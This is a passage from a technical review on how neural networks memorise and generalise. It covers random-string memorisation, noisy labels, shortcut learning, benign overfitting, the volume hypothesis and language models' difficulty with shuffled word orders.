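*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) studied this speed-up in transformers trained from scratch on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits. String frequencies followed Zipf's law, so some strings appeared far more often than others. A string counted as memorised when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. The models memorised the common strings first, but needed fewer showings to memorise the rare ones. In the 12-layer models, a string that was ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many showings, up to a limit that depended on the size of the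 model. Rare strings needed fewer showings because they were mostly shown later, when the model had become better at memorising. Papadimitriou and Prince found a similar pattern in word embeddings, which settle earlier for frequent words but change less with each exposure.

To test this directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after training on them once. Strings of only two symbols are therefore not inherently slow to memorise, although these were about a tenth as long as the longest strings Speicher and colleagues used.

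The one-layer models also show how practice helps. Attention learned to represent which string the model was reading, and the later layers stored the string's contents. When the researchers combined the attention weights from the end of training with the later layers from before the change of strings, the combined model recalled the old strings better than chance. The better the attention outputs distinguished between new strings, the better the model memorised them in a short burst of further training. Memorising thus depends on a skill that applies to any random string and that the model learns gradually. All the strings had the same entropy, so the experiment doesn't explain why Speicher and colleagues' low-entropy strings were slow to memorise.

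### Real text seems to show the opposite

Studies of ordinary training text have found that models reproduce simple passages more easily. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) measured a passage's complexity by how much a standard compression program could shrink it. They gave the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model the first 32 tokens of passages from its training data and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the 64 tokens that actually came next. Compressible passages needed fewer edits, and the model learned to reproduce them after fewer repetitions.

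This need not contradict the results for random strings, because a model can often continue a compressible passage without having memorised it. Speicher and colleagues showed this with strings made by repeating a short random block. When a 16-letter block is repeated 64 times, a model that has not been trained on the string can predict about 98% of its letters by copying earlier repetitions. Under Duan and colleagues' measure, this would count as excellent memorisation.

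The same problem affects *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Huang and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of passages from the training data of several open models, grouped them by how many edits the model's 50-token continuation needed, and calculated the entropy of all the tokens in each group. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the groups that needed more edits had higher entropy, with a correlation of 0.945. For individual passages in a smaller OLMo model, the correlation was only about 0.6.

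The correlation between groups is weak evidence about memorisation. It was just as strong (0.965) for test questions published after the model's training data, which the model could not have memorised. Well-reproduced passages are also much rarer than badly reproduced ones, so their groups contain fewer tokens, and small samples tend to underestimate entropy. When Huang and colleagues divided each group's entropy by the highest possible value for its number of different tokens, the relationship reversed, and the best-reproduced groups had the highest scores.

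Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, show that the choice of measure can reverse the result even within one experiment. They trained language models on strings from artificial grammars, some with higher entropy than others. By one measure, a model has memorised a string when its loss on the string falls below 0.2. The other, contextual memorisation, requires the loss to fall below the lowest level it would have reached without training on that string. This discounts whatever the model could have predicted by learning the grammar from other strings. To avoid retraining the model for every string, they usually estimated this level from unseen strings of similar frequency.

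At the epoch when the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model predicted new strings best, it had memorised none of the high-entropy strings and nearly all of the low-entropy ones by the fixed threshold. By the contextual measure, it had memorised nearly all of the high-entropy strings and only some of the low-entropy ones.

A similar reversal appeared when strings differed in frequency. Loss on three strings, from the most to the least frequent, fell below 0.2 at epochs 6, 10 and 12, but by the contextual measure the model memorised them in the opposite order. The most frequent string shared more grammatical rules with other strings, so the model could already predict it well without memorising it, and its loss had to fall further before it counted as memorised. The reversal did not appear in every language tested.

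Of the two measures, the contextual one is closer to the definition of memorisation used here. By that measure, Ghosh and colleagues' results agree in direction with Speicher and colleagues', although one study records when memorisation begins and the other when it is complete. On real text, Morris and colleagues subtracted what a reference model could predict and found that models memorised passages containing rare words the most. Of the twenty most memorised passages in a mainly English dataset, seventeen contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. This pattern is partly a result of measuring memorisation in bits, because a passage that the reference model already predicts well has few bits left to memorise.

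### Wrong labels in a pretrained language model

A random string has no rule that a language model could learn instead of memorising it. To make rule learning compete with memorisation, researchers can train a model on a task that has a rule and make some of the answers wrong.

An early example is *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021), which studied BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large amount of text. The researchers trained it further to recognise the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, with up to half of the labels shuffled. BERT first learned the general patterns. Its performance then stayed almost constant for several epochs before it began to memorise the wrong labels and got worse on new text. During this plateau, it gave the shuffled labels less often than random guessing would have,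 and with 30% of the labels wrong, its performance on validation text was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

The plateau depended on BERT's pretraining. The same network with random starting parameters had no plateau and was less robust to the wrong labels. But pretraining didn't have this effect in every kind of network. A pretrained image classifier began memorising wrong labels immediately.

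BERT also failed to learn correct labels when they were rare, so a model that ignores isolated wrong labels may ignore isolated correct ones too. When the researchers removed most of the sentences that contained a particular type of name, BERT needed at least 25 examples to start predicting that type, and about 100 before its performance levelled off.

### Right answers to wrongly labelled questions

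Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked inside models that had memorised wrong answers. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 5% of the training answers wrong. One task was to add two four-digit numbers. For the wrong answers, they changed every digit of the sum, so a model could not get any part of them by adding. The other task was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require combining two facts from the training text.

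Du and colleagues mostly measured the first digit or word of the answer. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the right first digit for nearly all the wrongly labelled sums, even though its training data never contained their right answers. After about step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong digits it had been trained on. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still added new numbers almost perfectly. The question-answering model behaved similarly. Results were also similar with 2% and 10% wrong answers, but Du and colleagues expect generalisation to fail once the share is high enough.

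The addition task favours learning the rule early because even partial knowledge helps. For example, the first digits of the two numbers narrow the first digit of the sum to two possibilities. Du and colleagues name grokking as a counterexample to the idea that generalisation always comes first.

They then examined how the model processed the sums whose wrong answers it had memorised. They applied its final output step to earlier layers' outputs to see what it would have answered at each point. At the third of four layers, it would have given the right digit about 50% of the time and the wrong one about 10%. At the last layer, it gave the right digit about 0% of the time and the wrong one about 100%. In the question-answering model, a linear classifier using the output of the sixth of eight layers could identify the right answer just over 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

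These figures show that the model often retains information about the right answer, but not that it works out the complete answer every time. Another test gives better evidence that the model can still add. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of a wrongly labelled sum, the model completed the correct answer almost perfectly.

Recalling a wrong answer also seems to depend on the steps that lead to the right one. To answer the question about Adam correctly, the model has to identify his mentor, but it could in principle recall a memorised wrong answer without doing so. When Du and colleagues removed information about this intermediate person from the model's internal state, it became worse at recalling the wrong answers as well. To recall them, the model used almost all the connections that it used for new questions.

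In Doshi and colleagues' modular addition networks, the neurons that handled addition were largely separate from those that handled the memorised errors. Du and colleagues' addition model instead stored the errors through small changes in how neurons in its later layers responded. Removing the memorised errors from a network like that could also damage its ability to add.

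## What the order of learning contributes to generalisation

Networks that could memorise random labels still generalise well from real data, and the order of learning is one possible reason. The argument has four steps:

1. Networks fit patterns shared by many training examples before they memorise individual ones.
2. Patterns shared by many training examples also hold for unseen examples.
3. Training ends before the network memorises much, or the memorisation does little harm.
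4. The trained network therefore predicts unseen examples well.

Most of the evidence supports the claim that networks learn shared patterns first. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) describes this order as reliable in both image classification and next-token prediction, at least for simpler statistical features. Long parities and arithmetic tables are exceptions. Networks can also generalise without this order, as in grokking, where Power and colleagues' Transformers memorised their training equations first and still learned to fill in the rest of the table. The order of learning therefore can't explain every case of generalisation, even if it does for ordinary images and text.

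Fitting many examples is good evidence that a rule will hold for new ones, but only if the network chose it from a fairly small set of rules. A rule that is wrong about 5% of all mangoes has a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 29,000, of being right about all 200 in the shopper's sample. Among a thousand rules this bad, probably none would fit the whole sample, but among a billion, about 35,000 would. A preference for simple rules helps by narrowing the choice. The calculation assumes that future mangoes come from the same source as the sample.

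### Networks can stop at the first pattern that works

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when two patterns both predict the label. They made 50,000 training images, each joining an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck. The photographs alone were nearly enough to predict the label, since a GoogLeNet trained only on them reached 95.4% accuracy.

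Four convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy on images that each joined a digit and a photograph, using only the digits. When the researchers replaced each digit with one from a randomly chosen image, the predictions became no better than chance. Replacing the photographs in the same way had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the experiment and reported accuracies of about 48% with random digits and 99.9% with random photographs.

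These networks generalise perfectly by the usual test, because new images from the same source also pair 0s with cars. They would fail wherever that pairing no longer held. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions where people want to use the network.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut hurt accuracy even on new data from the same source. Each example had 50 features. One was simple, with a single cut-off separating the classes, but it gave no information for 10% of examples, so it predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted the class perfectly, but its values alternated between the classes in seven bands, so using it required six cut-offs. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy, while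 those trained with it used none of the complex features and reached only about 95%.

Accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature misclassified. They fitted a simple pattern first and then memorised the exceptions, as the order of learning predicts, which made them generalise worse. Frequency can't explain why they relied on the simple feature, because the complex features predicted the label correctly more often.

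A likely cause is that once a network predicts the label confidently from one pattern, little gradient remains for learning another. Li and colleagues identified this effect in experiments with added patches. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, neither combining several independently trained networks nor adversarial training solved the problem.

The networks may still contain information about the photographs that they don't use. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a series of small perceptrons on the joined images and prevented each new one from using the strongest directions in the weights of the earlier ones. The early networks relied on the digits, while later ones relied heavily on the photographs. Yunis then trained a linear classifier to distinguish cars from trucks using the middle layers of five early networks. It was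 right 65% of the time, compared with 69% for later networks and 50% for guessing.

This is weak evidence that the early networks had learned about cars and trucks. Yunis says the classifier's size probably inflates both figures, and even layers with random weights pass on some information about their input. Testing untrained networks the same way would show how much of the 65% comes from training. In a similar experiment, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found signs that training on joined images made a network lose the random features it started with, which would leave it with less information about the photographs.

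### When a complex feature pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the images. You could describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send whatever extra information the rule leaves necessary. The total cost in bits is

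total cost = L(p) + Σ log₂(1/p(y|x))

L(p) is the description length of model p, and the sum is the model's loss over the training examples. A complex rule takes longer to describe, but its description is counted only once, while the total reduction in loss from using it grows with every example.

Suppose handwritten digits are labelled by whether they are at least 5. Colour predicts the label correctly in 75% of images, and shape does in all of them. A rule based on colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and one based on shape leaves none. Say the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,000. The table compares the total number of bits needed to encode the labels using each rule with the number needed to list them directly.

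| Images | List the labels | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 861 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,163 | 2,000 |

Below about 265 images, listing the labels is cheapest, so memorising them is the best strategy. The colour rule is then cheapest until its extra loss outweighs the longer description of the shape rule:

N = (2,000 − 50) / 0.81 ≈ 2,400 images

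Making the colour less reliable brings this point forward. Making the shapes harder to describe delays it.

The description lengths in this example are invented. To estimate real ones, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing datasets in which only one feature predicted the label. At each size, they measured the loss on the next block of examples, then added up how far these losses exceeded the final loss. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it.

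They tested the theory on coloured digits, using perceptrons with two hidden layers. They trained separate networks on datasets of many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which mattered most. In one set-up, colour matched the label 75% of the time, and the networks switched from colour to shape at about the predicted dataset size. In another, shape matched the label only 85% of the time, and a watermark showed which of two colour codes an image used. The watermark was one of 100 patterns that the network had to memorise. Networks relied on shape at moderate dataset sizes and on the watermark at larger ones. More data can therefore make a network depend on details that won't carry over to other conditions.

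Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This fit is impressive, but the prediction has an advantage because it uses measurements of how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone. The theory adds an account of what happens when the features compete. It concerns networks trained to convergence on different amounts of data, so it does not directly predict the order of learning within one run. The features were also easy to separate, and real networks changed their reliance on them gradually, not all at once.

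The theory also helps explain Shah and colleagues' results. In the joined images, the digits already predict every label, so learning about the photographs would save no bits at any dataset size. In the 50-feature experiment, a complex feature saves 1 bit per label when it is the only useful feature, but only 0.1 bits once the network has learned the simple one. By this reasoning, a network would need roughly ten times as many examples to learn a complex feature in addition to the simple one as to learn the complex feature alone. Varying the dataset size would test this.

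### Fitting noise without much harm

Image classifiers often reach their best accuracy before they fit wrong labels, so stopping training early can help, as can dropout. But networks that fit all their training data can also generalise well, and Du and colleagues' transformers memorised wrong sums while still adding new numbers almost perfectly. Any explanation of generalisation based on the order of learning must also cover why such memorisation is harmless.

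Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training targets perfectly while still predicting new examples almost as well as possible. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this can happen in a linear model. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights usually fit the data. They studied the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights and proved that its overfitting can be benign only if the number of directions in parameter space that hardly matter for prediction is much larger than the number of examples.

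A rough calculation shows why these directions help. Suppose each example has 10,000 irrelevant features, each randomly 1 or −1. To raise its prediction for one mislabelled example by 1, the model can change each of the 10,000 weights by 0.0001. A new example has different random features, so these changes mostly cancel, and the model's prediction for it typically moves by only 0.01. Fitting 100 errors moves that prediction by about 0.1. With only 100 irrelevant features, fitting a single error would move it by about 0.1.

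In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at this same smallest-weight solution, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes. But a formula gives the same weights without any training:

w = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs, y contains the targets, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. The predictions are equally good either way, so in this case their quality depends only on which solution the method reaches, not on the order of learning.

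Benign overfitting is also less common than the linear theory might suggest. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that we should not generally expect it even in linear regression, because it depends on the data following a linear rule. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) finds that deep networks used in practice often show "tempered" overfitting, in which fitting noise makes the predictions worse but doesn't ruin them. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks with 20% wrong labels are an example. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for two-layer networks on a simple kind of data, overfitting changes gradually from tempered to benign as the number of input dimensions grows.

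### Some rare cases have to be memorised

Stopping before a network fits individual examples can also reduce accuracy. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data contain many rare types, a learner must fit examples it has seen only once to get close to the best possible accuracy.

Say a network trains on 1,000 photographs of birds. Ten common kinds make up 75% of all photographs. Another 200 rare kinds make up 20%, each accounting for one photograph in a thousand. The remaining 5% are oddities, such as a bird hidden behind a branch, that resemble nothing else. On average, about 74 of the rare kinds will be missing from the training set, about 74 will appear once, and the other 52 or so will appear more than once.

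If the network can't infer a rare kind's label from other birds, it will get the 74 missing kinds wrong whatever it does. But it can learn the 74 kinds that appear once by fitting the one photograph of each. The kinds that appear once make up 7.4% of new photographs, so failing to fit them would add about 7.4 percentage points to the error rate.

The training set also contains about 50 oddities, and fitting them doesn't help the network generalise. A single photograph isn't enough to distinguish an oddity from a rare kind that will appear again, so the network has to fit both to benefit from the rare kinds. Feldman's memorisation score is high for both, although only fitting the oddities counts as memorisation under the definition used here.

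Feldman gives a larger case with 50,000 training examples from 50,000 types, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that didn't fit these single examples would have an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled gull is one of hundreds of gulls in the data, the others show what its label should be, and memorising the error may do harm. If the gull is the only bird of its kind, its recorded label is usually still the best guess. Feldman's argument therefore assumes that labels are mostly right. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting experiments with images and text, but warns that memorisation may reduce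 accuracy when many labels are wrong.

Fitting rare cases can help a network handle new combinations of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add the values of three pictured symbols, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each picture separately before combining the results could handle new sums containing two of these rare symbols if they had memorised the training data. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay prevented memorisation, or if they processed all three pictures together.

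### Do most networks that fit the data generalise anyway?

The order of learning may also be a by-product of something else that explains generalisation. According to the volume hypothesis, most parameter settings that fit the training data also generalise. Gradient descent would then find one that generalises because the others are rare, whatever it learned first. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random parameters tend to produce simple functions, which makes this plausible. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this tendency to the design of the network, and argues that simple functions generalise as long as they fit the data.

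Guess and Check directly tests whether generalisation depends on the order of learning. It draws all of a network's parameters at random, keeps the network if it fits the training data, and otherwise tries again. The network isn't learned gradually, so there is no order of learning. Chiang and others reported in 2022 that networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in that comparison of trained and randomly drawn networks. The trained networks had started with such large weights that training nearly stopped once they fitted the data. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Randomly drawn networks that fitted all 16 had an average test accuracy of 82.8%. Trained networks reached 83.6% with the large starting weights but 96.3% with standard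 weights. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones and had little effect on the random ones.

Guess and Check works only for tiny datasets. If a network's answers were coin flips, only one network in 65,536 would fit 16 yes-or-no labels, and each extra label would halve the chance. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore used a method from physics to estimate how many networks with weights restricted to 1 or −1 have each combination of training and test accuracy. The method moves through the possible weight settings, favouring accuracy combinations it has visited less often. The table shows the test accuracy of their basic network on MNIST, for weight settings that fitted all the training images.

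| Training images | Typical random network | Full-batch gradient descent | Small-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's advantage was 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and 5 to 14 points with 600, across three network designs and two datasets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume of good solutions matters more as datasets grow. They say this could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with work by Yang and others, who used larger datasets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as trained ones.

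The trend is not entirely clear. Between 300 and 600 images, the advantage of small-batch training grew slightly in three of the six comparisons. Differences in percentage points can also mislead when accuracy is rising. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, this ratio fell.

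The theoretical results are mixed too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied simplified networks that recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements. As the networks get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than choosing weights without looking at the data, but its generalisation can become perfect as they get deeper, at least for linear networks with suitably scaled weights. Gradient descent generalised well in their experiments at every width and depth tested.

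### What would separate order from volume

Gradient descent could improve generalisation for reasons other than the order of learning. Peleg and Hein attribute the advantage of wide trained networks to larger margins, meaning that examples lie further from the decision boundary. Gradient descent might produce those margins late in training, whatever the network learned first.

A better test would change the order while keeping the network, the data and the final training accuracy the same. Test accuracy should then change if order matters, but stay about the same if nearly all solutions that fit the training data generalise. Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. A small learning rate made the network learn the added patches first and left it much worse at recognising ordinary photographs. But the learning rate may also affect the final solution in other ways.

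Das and colleagues found that networks that fitted nearly all of the same training labels differed widely in test accuracy when their initial weights differed in size. This counts against the strongest form of the volume hypothesis. Good solutions may still be the most common, but a poorly chosen training procedure can evidently miss them. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the order of learning.

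To test whether the order of learning matters for generalisation, researchers could train one group of networks to memorise random labels for the training images, then train it on the real labels until it fitted them all. They would compare this group with networks trained only on the real labels, whose weights were the same size at the start of that training. They would also need to estimate the accuracy of typical random solutions with thousands of examples instead of hundreds. If those solutions were as accurate as ordinary trained networks, the order of learning would be unnecessary for generalisation. If they were much less accurate, and memorising first lowered the trained networks' accuracy towards theirs, order would be the better explanation.

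## Why sequence models learn some languages and datasets better than others

A language model may do better on recipes than on personal letters. A natural explanation is that recipes are more regular, because the same phrases recur and each step limits what can come next. Networks usually fit frequent, regular patterns before they memorise individual examples, so a model should learn the recipes faster or more completely. To support this explanation, researchers have to show that the model actually learned the recipes better and that regularity is the reason.

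### Why lower perplexity isn't enough

Researchers usually compare datasets by perplexity, which converts the loss into a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity = 2^(loss in bits per token)

A loss of 3 bits per token gives a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Like the loss, perplexity depends on both conditional entropy and excess loss, so a low value can mean that the model has learned the dataset well or that the data contained little uncertainty.

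To show that a model learns one text better than another, researchers must show that its excess loss (its loss minus the text's entropy) is lower after the same amount of training or falls faster. They can't calculate excess loss for real text because they don't know its entropy, but they can alter a text in ways that leave its entropy unchanged and compare the model's loss on the two versions.

### English in the wrong order

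The best-known experiments of this kind tested a 2023 claim by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) rearranged a collection of English text in several ways and trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on each version, five times with different random seeds.

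The table applies their main rules to an invented sentence, "she opened the old red door". The experiments moved tokens, some of which are only parts of words.

| Version | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A new random order for every sentence | red the she door old opened |
| Fixed by length | One arbitrary order for all six-token sentences, another for all seven-token ones, and so on | old she door opened red the |
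| Local | A fixed reordering within each group of three tokens | the she opened door old red |
| Alternate | Every other token first, then the rest | she the red opened old door |
| Reversed | Last token first | door red old the opened she |

After about 500 training steps, the perplexities differed clearly. The random version had the highest, followed by the versions with an order fixed by length. The local versions came next, with higher perplexities for groups of ten tokens than for groups of five or three. The three-token and alternate versions came closest to English, but unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Reversing sentences made much less difference.

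The result for the random version is weak evidence about learning, because a random order adds entropy. Ten different tokens can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so specifying the order takes about 21.8 bits, or 2.2 bits per token. Even a perfect model would have a higher perplexity on this version than on English.

The other shuffles are reversible. Each English sentence becomes exactly one shuffled sentence, with the same length and probability, and each shuffled sentence comes from exactly one English sentence. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so the total entropy stays the same. Since the number of tokens is also unchanged, so is the lowest possible average loss per token. When GPT-2 has a higher perplexity on one of these versions than on English, the whole difference is excess loss.

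Kallini and colleagues also found that models learned a verb-marking rule later when the marker was moved away from the verb. In three further versions, they replaced the endings of present-tense verbs with a marker for singular or plural, placed directly after the verb, four tokens later or four words later. To see how the models chose the marker, the researchers took the internal state that a model computed for a plural subject and inserted it while the model processed a singular one. With the marker directly after the verb, this swap changed the model's choice nearly every time by about step 1,500, earlier than in the other two versions. All three models eventually tracked the subject in the same way.

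### What the last few symbols reveal

Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency for parts of a text that help to predict each other to be close together. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their m-local entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who can see only the previous m − 1 symbols:

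Hₘ = Σ_c Pr(c) · Σ_y Pr(y|c) log₂(1/Pr(y|c))

Here c runs over all sequences of m − 1 symbols, and y over everything that can come next, including the end of the string. With m = 2, the measure uses only one previous symbol. As m grows, it approaches the ordinary conditional entropy, which uses the whole context.

A small invented language shows how a reversible shuffle can change local entropy. Each sentence consists of two word pairs, and each pair is either "salt pepper" or "fish chips", with equal probability. The four possible sentences are equally likely, so the total entropy is 2 bits. "Pepper" always follows "salt". Swapping the second and third words turns "salt pepper fish chips" into "salt fish pepper chips". The total entropy is still 2 bits, but any of the four words can now follow "salt", each equally often, and the 2-local entropy rises from 0.75 to 1.75 bits. A reader who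 remembers the whole sentence so far can still predict the last two words with certainty, but has to look further back to do so.

Someya and colleagues applied reversible shuffles to about 200,000 sentences of newspaper text. They used 20 random variants of most shuffles, which gave 124 versions of the text, including the original. The table shows estimates of m-local entropy for some of these versions, averaged over the variants when a shuffle had several.

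| Version | 2-local entropy | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 6.67 | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 6.98 | 2.98 |
| Alternate tokens | 7.91 | 3.76 |
| Local, groups of three | 8.12 | 3.68 |
| Local, groups of seven | 8.47 | 4.03 |
| Order fixed by length | 8.77 | 4.60 |

They then trained a small transformer and an LSTM on every version. For both networks, differences in 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in test loss between versions. The shuffles don't change the total entropy, so all of this variation is in excess loss. The measure also explains why reversed English is easy to learn. Each word keeps the same neighbours, and the last few symbols are almost as informative about the next one as in ordinary English.

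The values in the table are probably too low, because the researchers fitted simple word-sequence models to the same text they used to score them. They checked this method on artificial languages with known answers, where its error at m = 4 was about 1.5% with 200,000 strings, but those languages had at most 48 symbols. If the bias is similar for every version, it would not change the ranking much.

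Someya and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, so it is harder to tell whether local uncertainty itself causes the difficulty. The shuffles that raise m-local entropy most also break up phrases and put related words further apart, and they may make useful patterns rarer. In English, a noun often comes soon after "the", whatever the length of the sentence. After a shuffle that depends on length, the noun's position relative to "the" differs between eight-token and nine-token sentences, so the network has fewer examples of each arrangement to learn from. Pattern frequency could therefore explain part of the apparent preference for local information.

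### Random languages with known entropy

To check that the result didn't depend on English, Someya and colleagues also generated 225 artificial languages from random finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of states. At each step it either stops or writes a symbol and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. These probabilities determine the entropy exactly, so the researchers could subtract it from the networks' loss and compare the excess loss.

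The languages fell into nine groups of 25, one for each combination of number of states (16, 24 or 32) and number of symbols (32, 48 or 64). In every group, languages with higher m-local entropy tended to have higher excess loss. With m = 3, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.86 for transformers and from 0.12 to 0.70 for LSTMs. The average was about 0.71 for transformers, which corresponds to roughly half of the variation in excess loss, and about 0.39 for LSTMs, which corresponds to roughly 15%.

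This experiment is the most direct support for the idea that models learn more regular languages better, because it measures excess loss in languages that differ in regularity. It is weaker evidence that local uncertainty itself has an effect, because total entropy varied between machines, whereas it was constant in the shuffled English. A machine that makes many unpredictable choices has both high total entropy and high local entropy, so either could account for the higher excess loss. Among machines with the same number of symbols, those with more states also produced languages with higher excess loss.

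### Are the hard languages just more complex?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that these experiments show less about "impossible" languages than Kallini and colleagues suggest. Random shuffles leave no word order to learn, and a shuffle that depends on sentence length creates a different random language for each length. They say it is unsurprising that several such languages are harder to learn than one. Models learned other supposedly impossible languages, such as partly reversed English, almost as easily as ordinary English. Bowers and Mitchell conclude that language models lack the built-in biases that help children learn language.

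Whether models learn as children do is a separate question from whether regularity helps them learn. On regularity, the critique mostly fits the explanation under test, because it attributes the models' difficulty to complexity and randomness. But "more complex" needs a stated measure, as "simple" did for image classifiers. By one common measure, the shuffled languages are hardly more complex than English.

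In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words in European Parliament speeches in ten languages, using one fixed order for each sentence length from 1 to 80 words. Writing down 80 arbitrary orders takes about 14,000 bits (less than two kilobytes), or about 0.02 bits for each of the 650,000 training sentences. A learner that could find these orders would therefore need almost no extra information to describe the shuffled text. The models nevertheless had much more trouble with it than with the original. As with parity, a rule that is short to write down can still be hard for gradient descent to find.

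Shuffled sentences are hard to learn partly because a language model processes text from left to right, without access to the sentence's full length. The length determines which of the 80 orders applies, so the model can't identify the order at the start of a sentence. A perfect predictor would weigh all the possible lengths, but that calculation is complicated for a small network to learn.

Mayer Martins and colleagues also varied how irregular the order was. They drew each order π with a probability proportional to

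e^(−θd(π))

where d(π) is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original. Large positive values of θ leave sentences almost intact, zero makes every order equally likely, and large negative values reverse the sentences. In all ten languages, loss rose as θ approached zero from either side. Reversed orders were nearly as easy as the corresponding forward ones: the difference was only about 6% of the increase caused by a fully irregular order. This is good evidence that irregularity causes the difficulty, not unfamiliarity to humans.

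Kallini and colleagues moved tokens, whereas Mayer Martins and colleagues moved whole words. When Mayer Martins and colleagues moved tokens instead, loss rose further, especially in Czech, Latvian, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, whose words tend to consist of more tokens. Scattering the pieces of words therefore probably caused some of the difficulty in Kallini and colleagues' experiments.

The order of the training examples also matters. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained networks on 96 artificial languages that differed in seven choices of word order, such as whether the verb comes before its object. The networks saw sentences of three to eight words, either mixed together or with the shortest first. On new sentences of the same lengths, LSTMs' perplexities for the 96 languages under one schedule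 had almost no correlation (0.04) with those under the other. The languages and test sentences were the same under both schedules, so differences in entropy can't explain why the ranking changed. However, the LSTMs' perplexities differed little between languages, so small changes in perplexity could alter the ranking.

### When a fixed order lowers perplexity

In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues extended the shuffling experiments to twelve languages, using translations of the same sentences. In eleven of them, GPT-2 Small had a lower average perplexity on the unaltered text than on every shuffled or reversed version, at every stage of training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant.

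Another of their experiments shows how easily perplexity can be misleading. They rearranged noun phrases in English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese so that articles, numbers, adjectives and nouns always came in the same order. They tried five orders, including two that linguists have not found as the normal order in any language. All five gave lower average perplexities than natural text in all four languages, but the differences were significant only for some orders in English.

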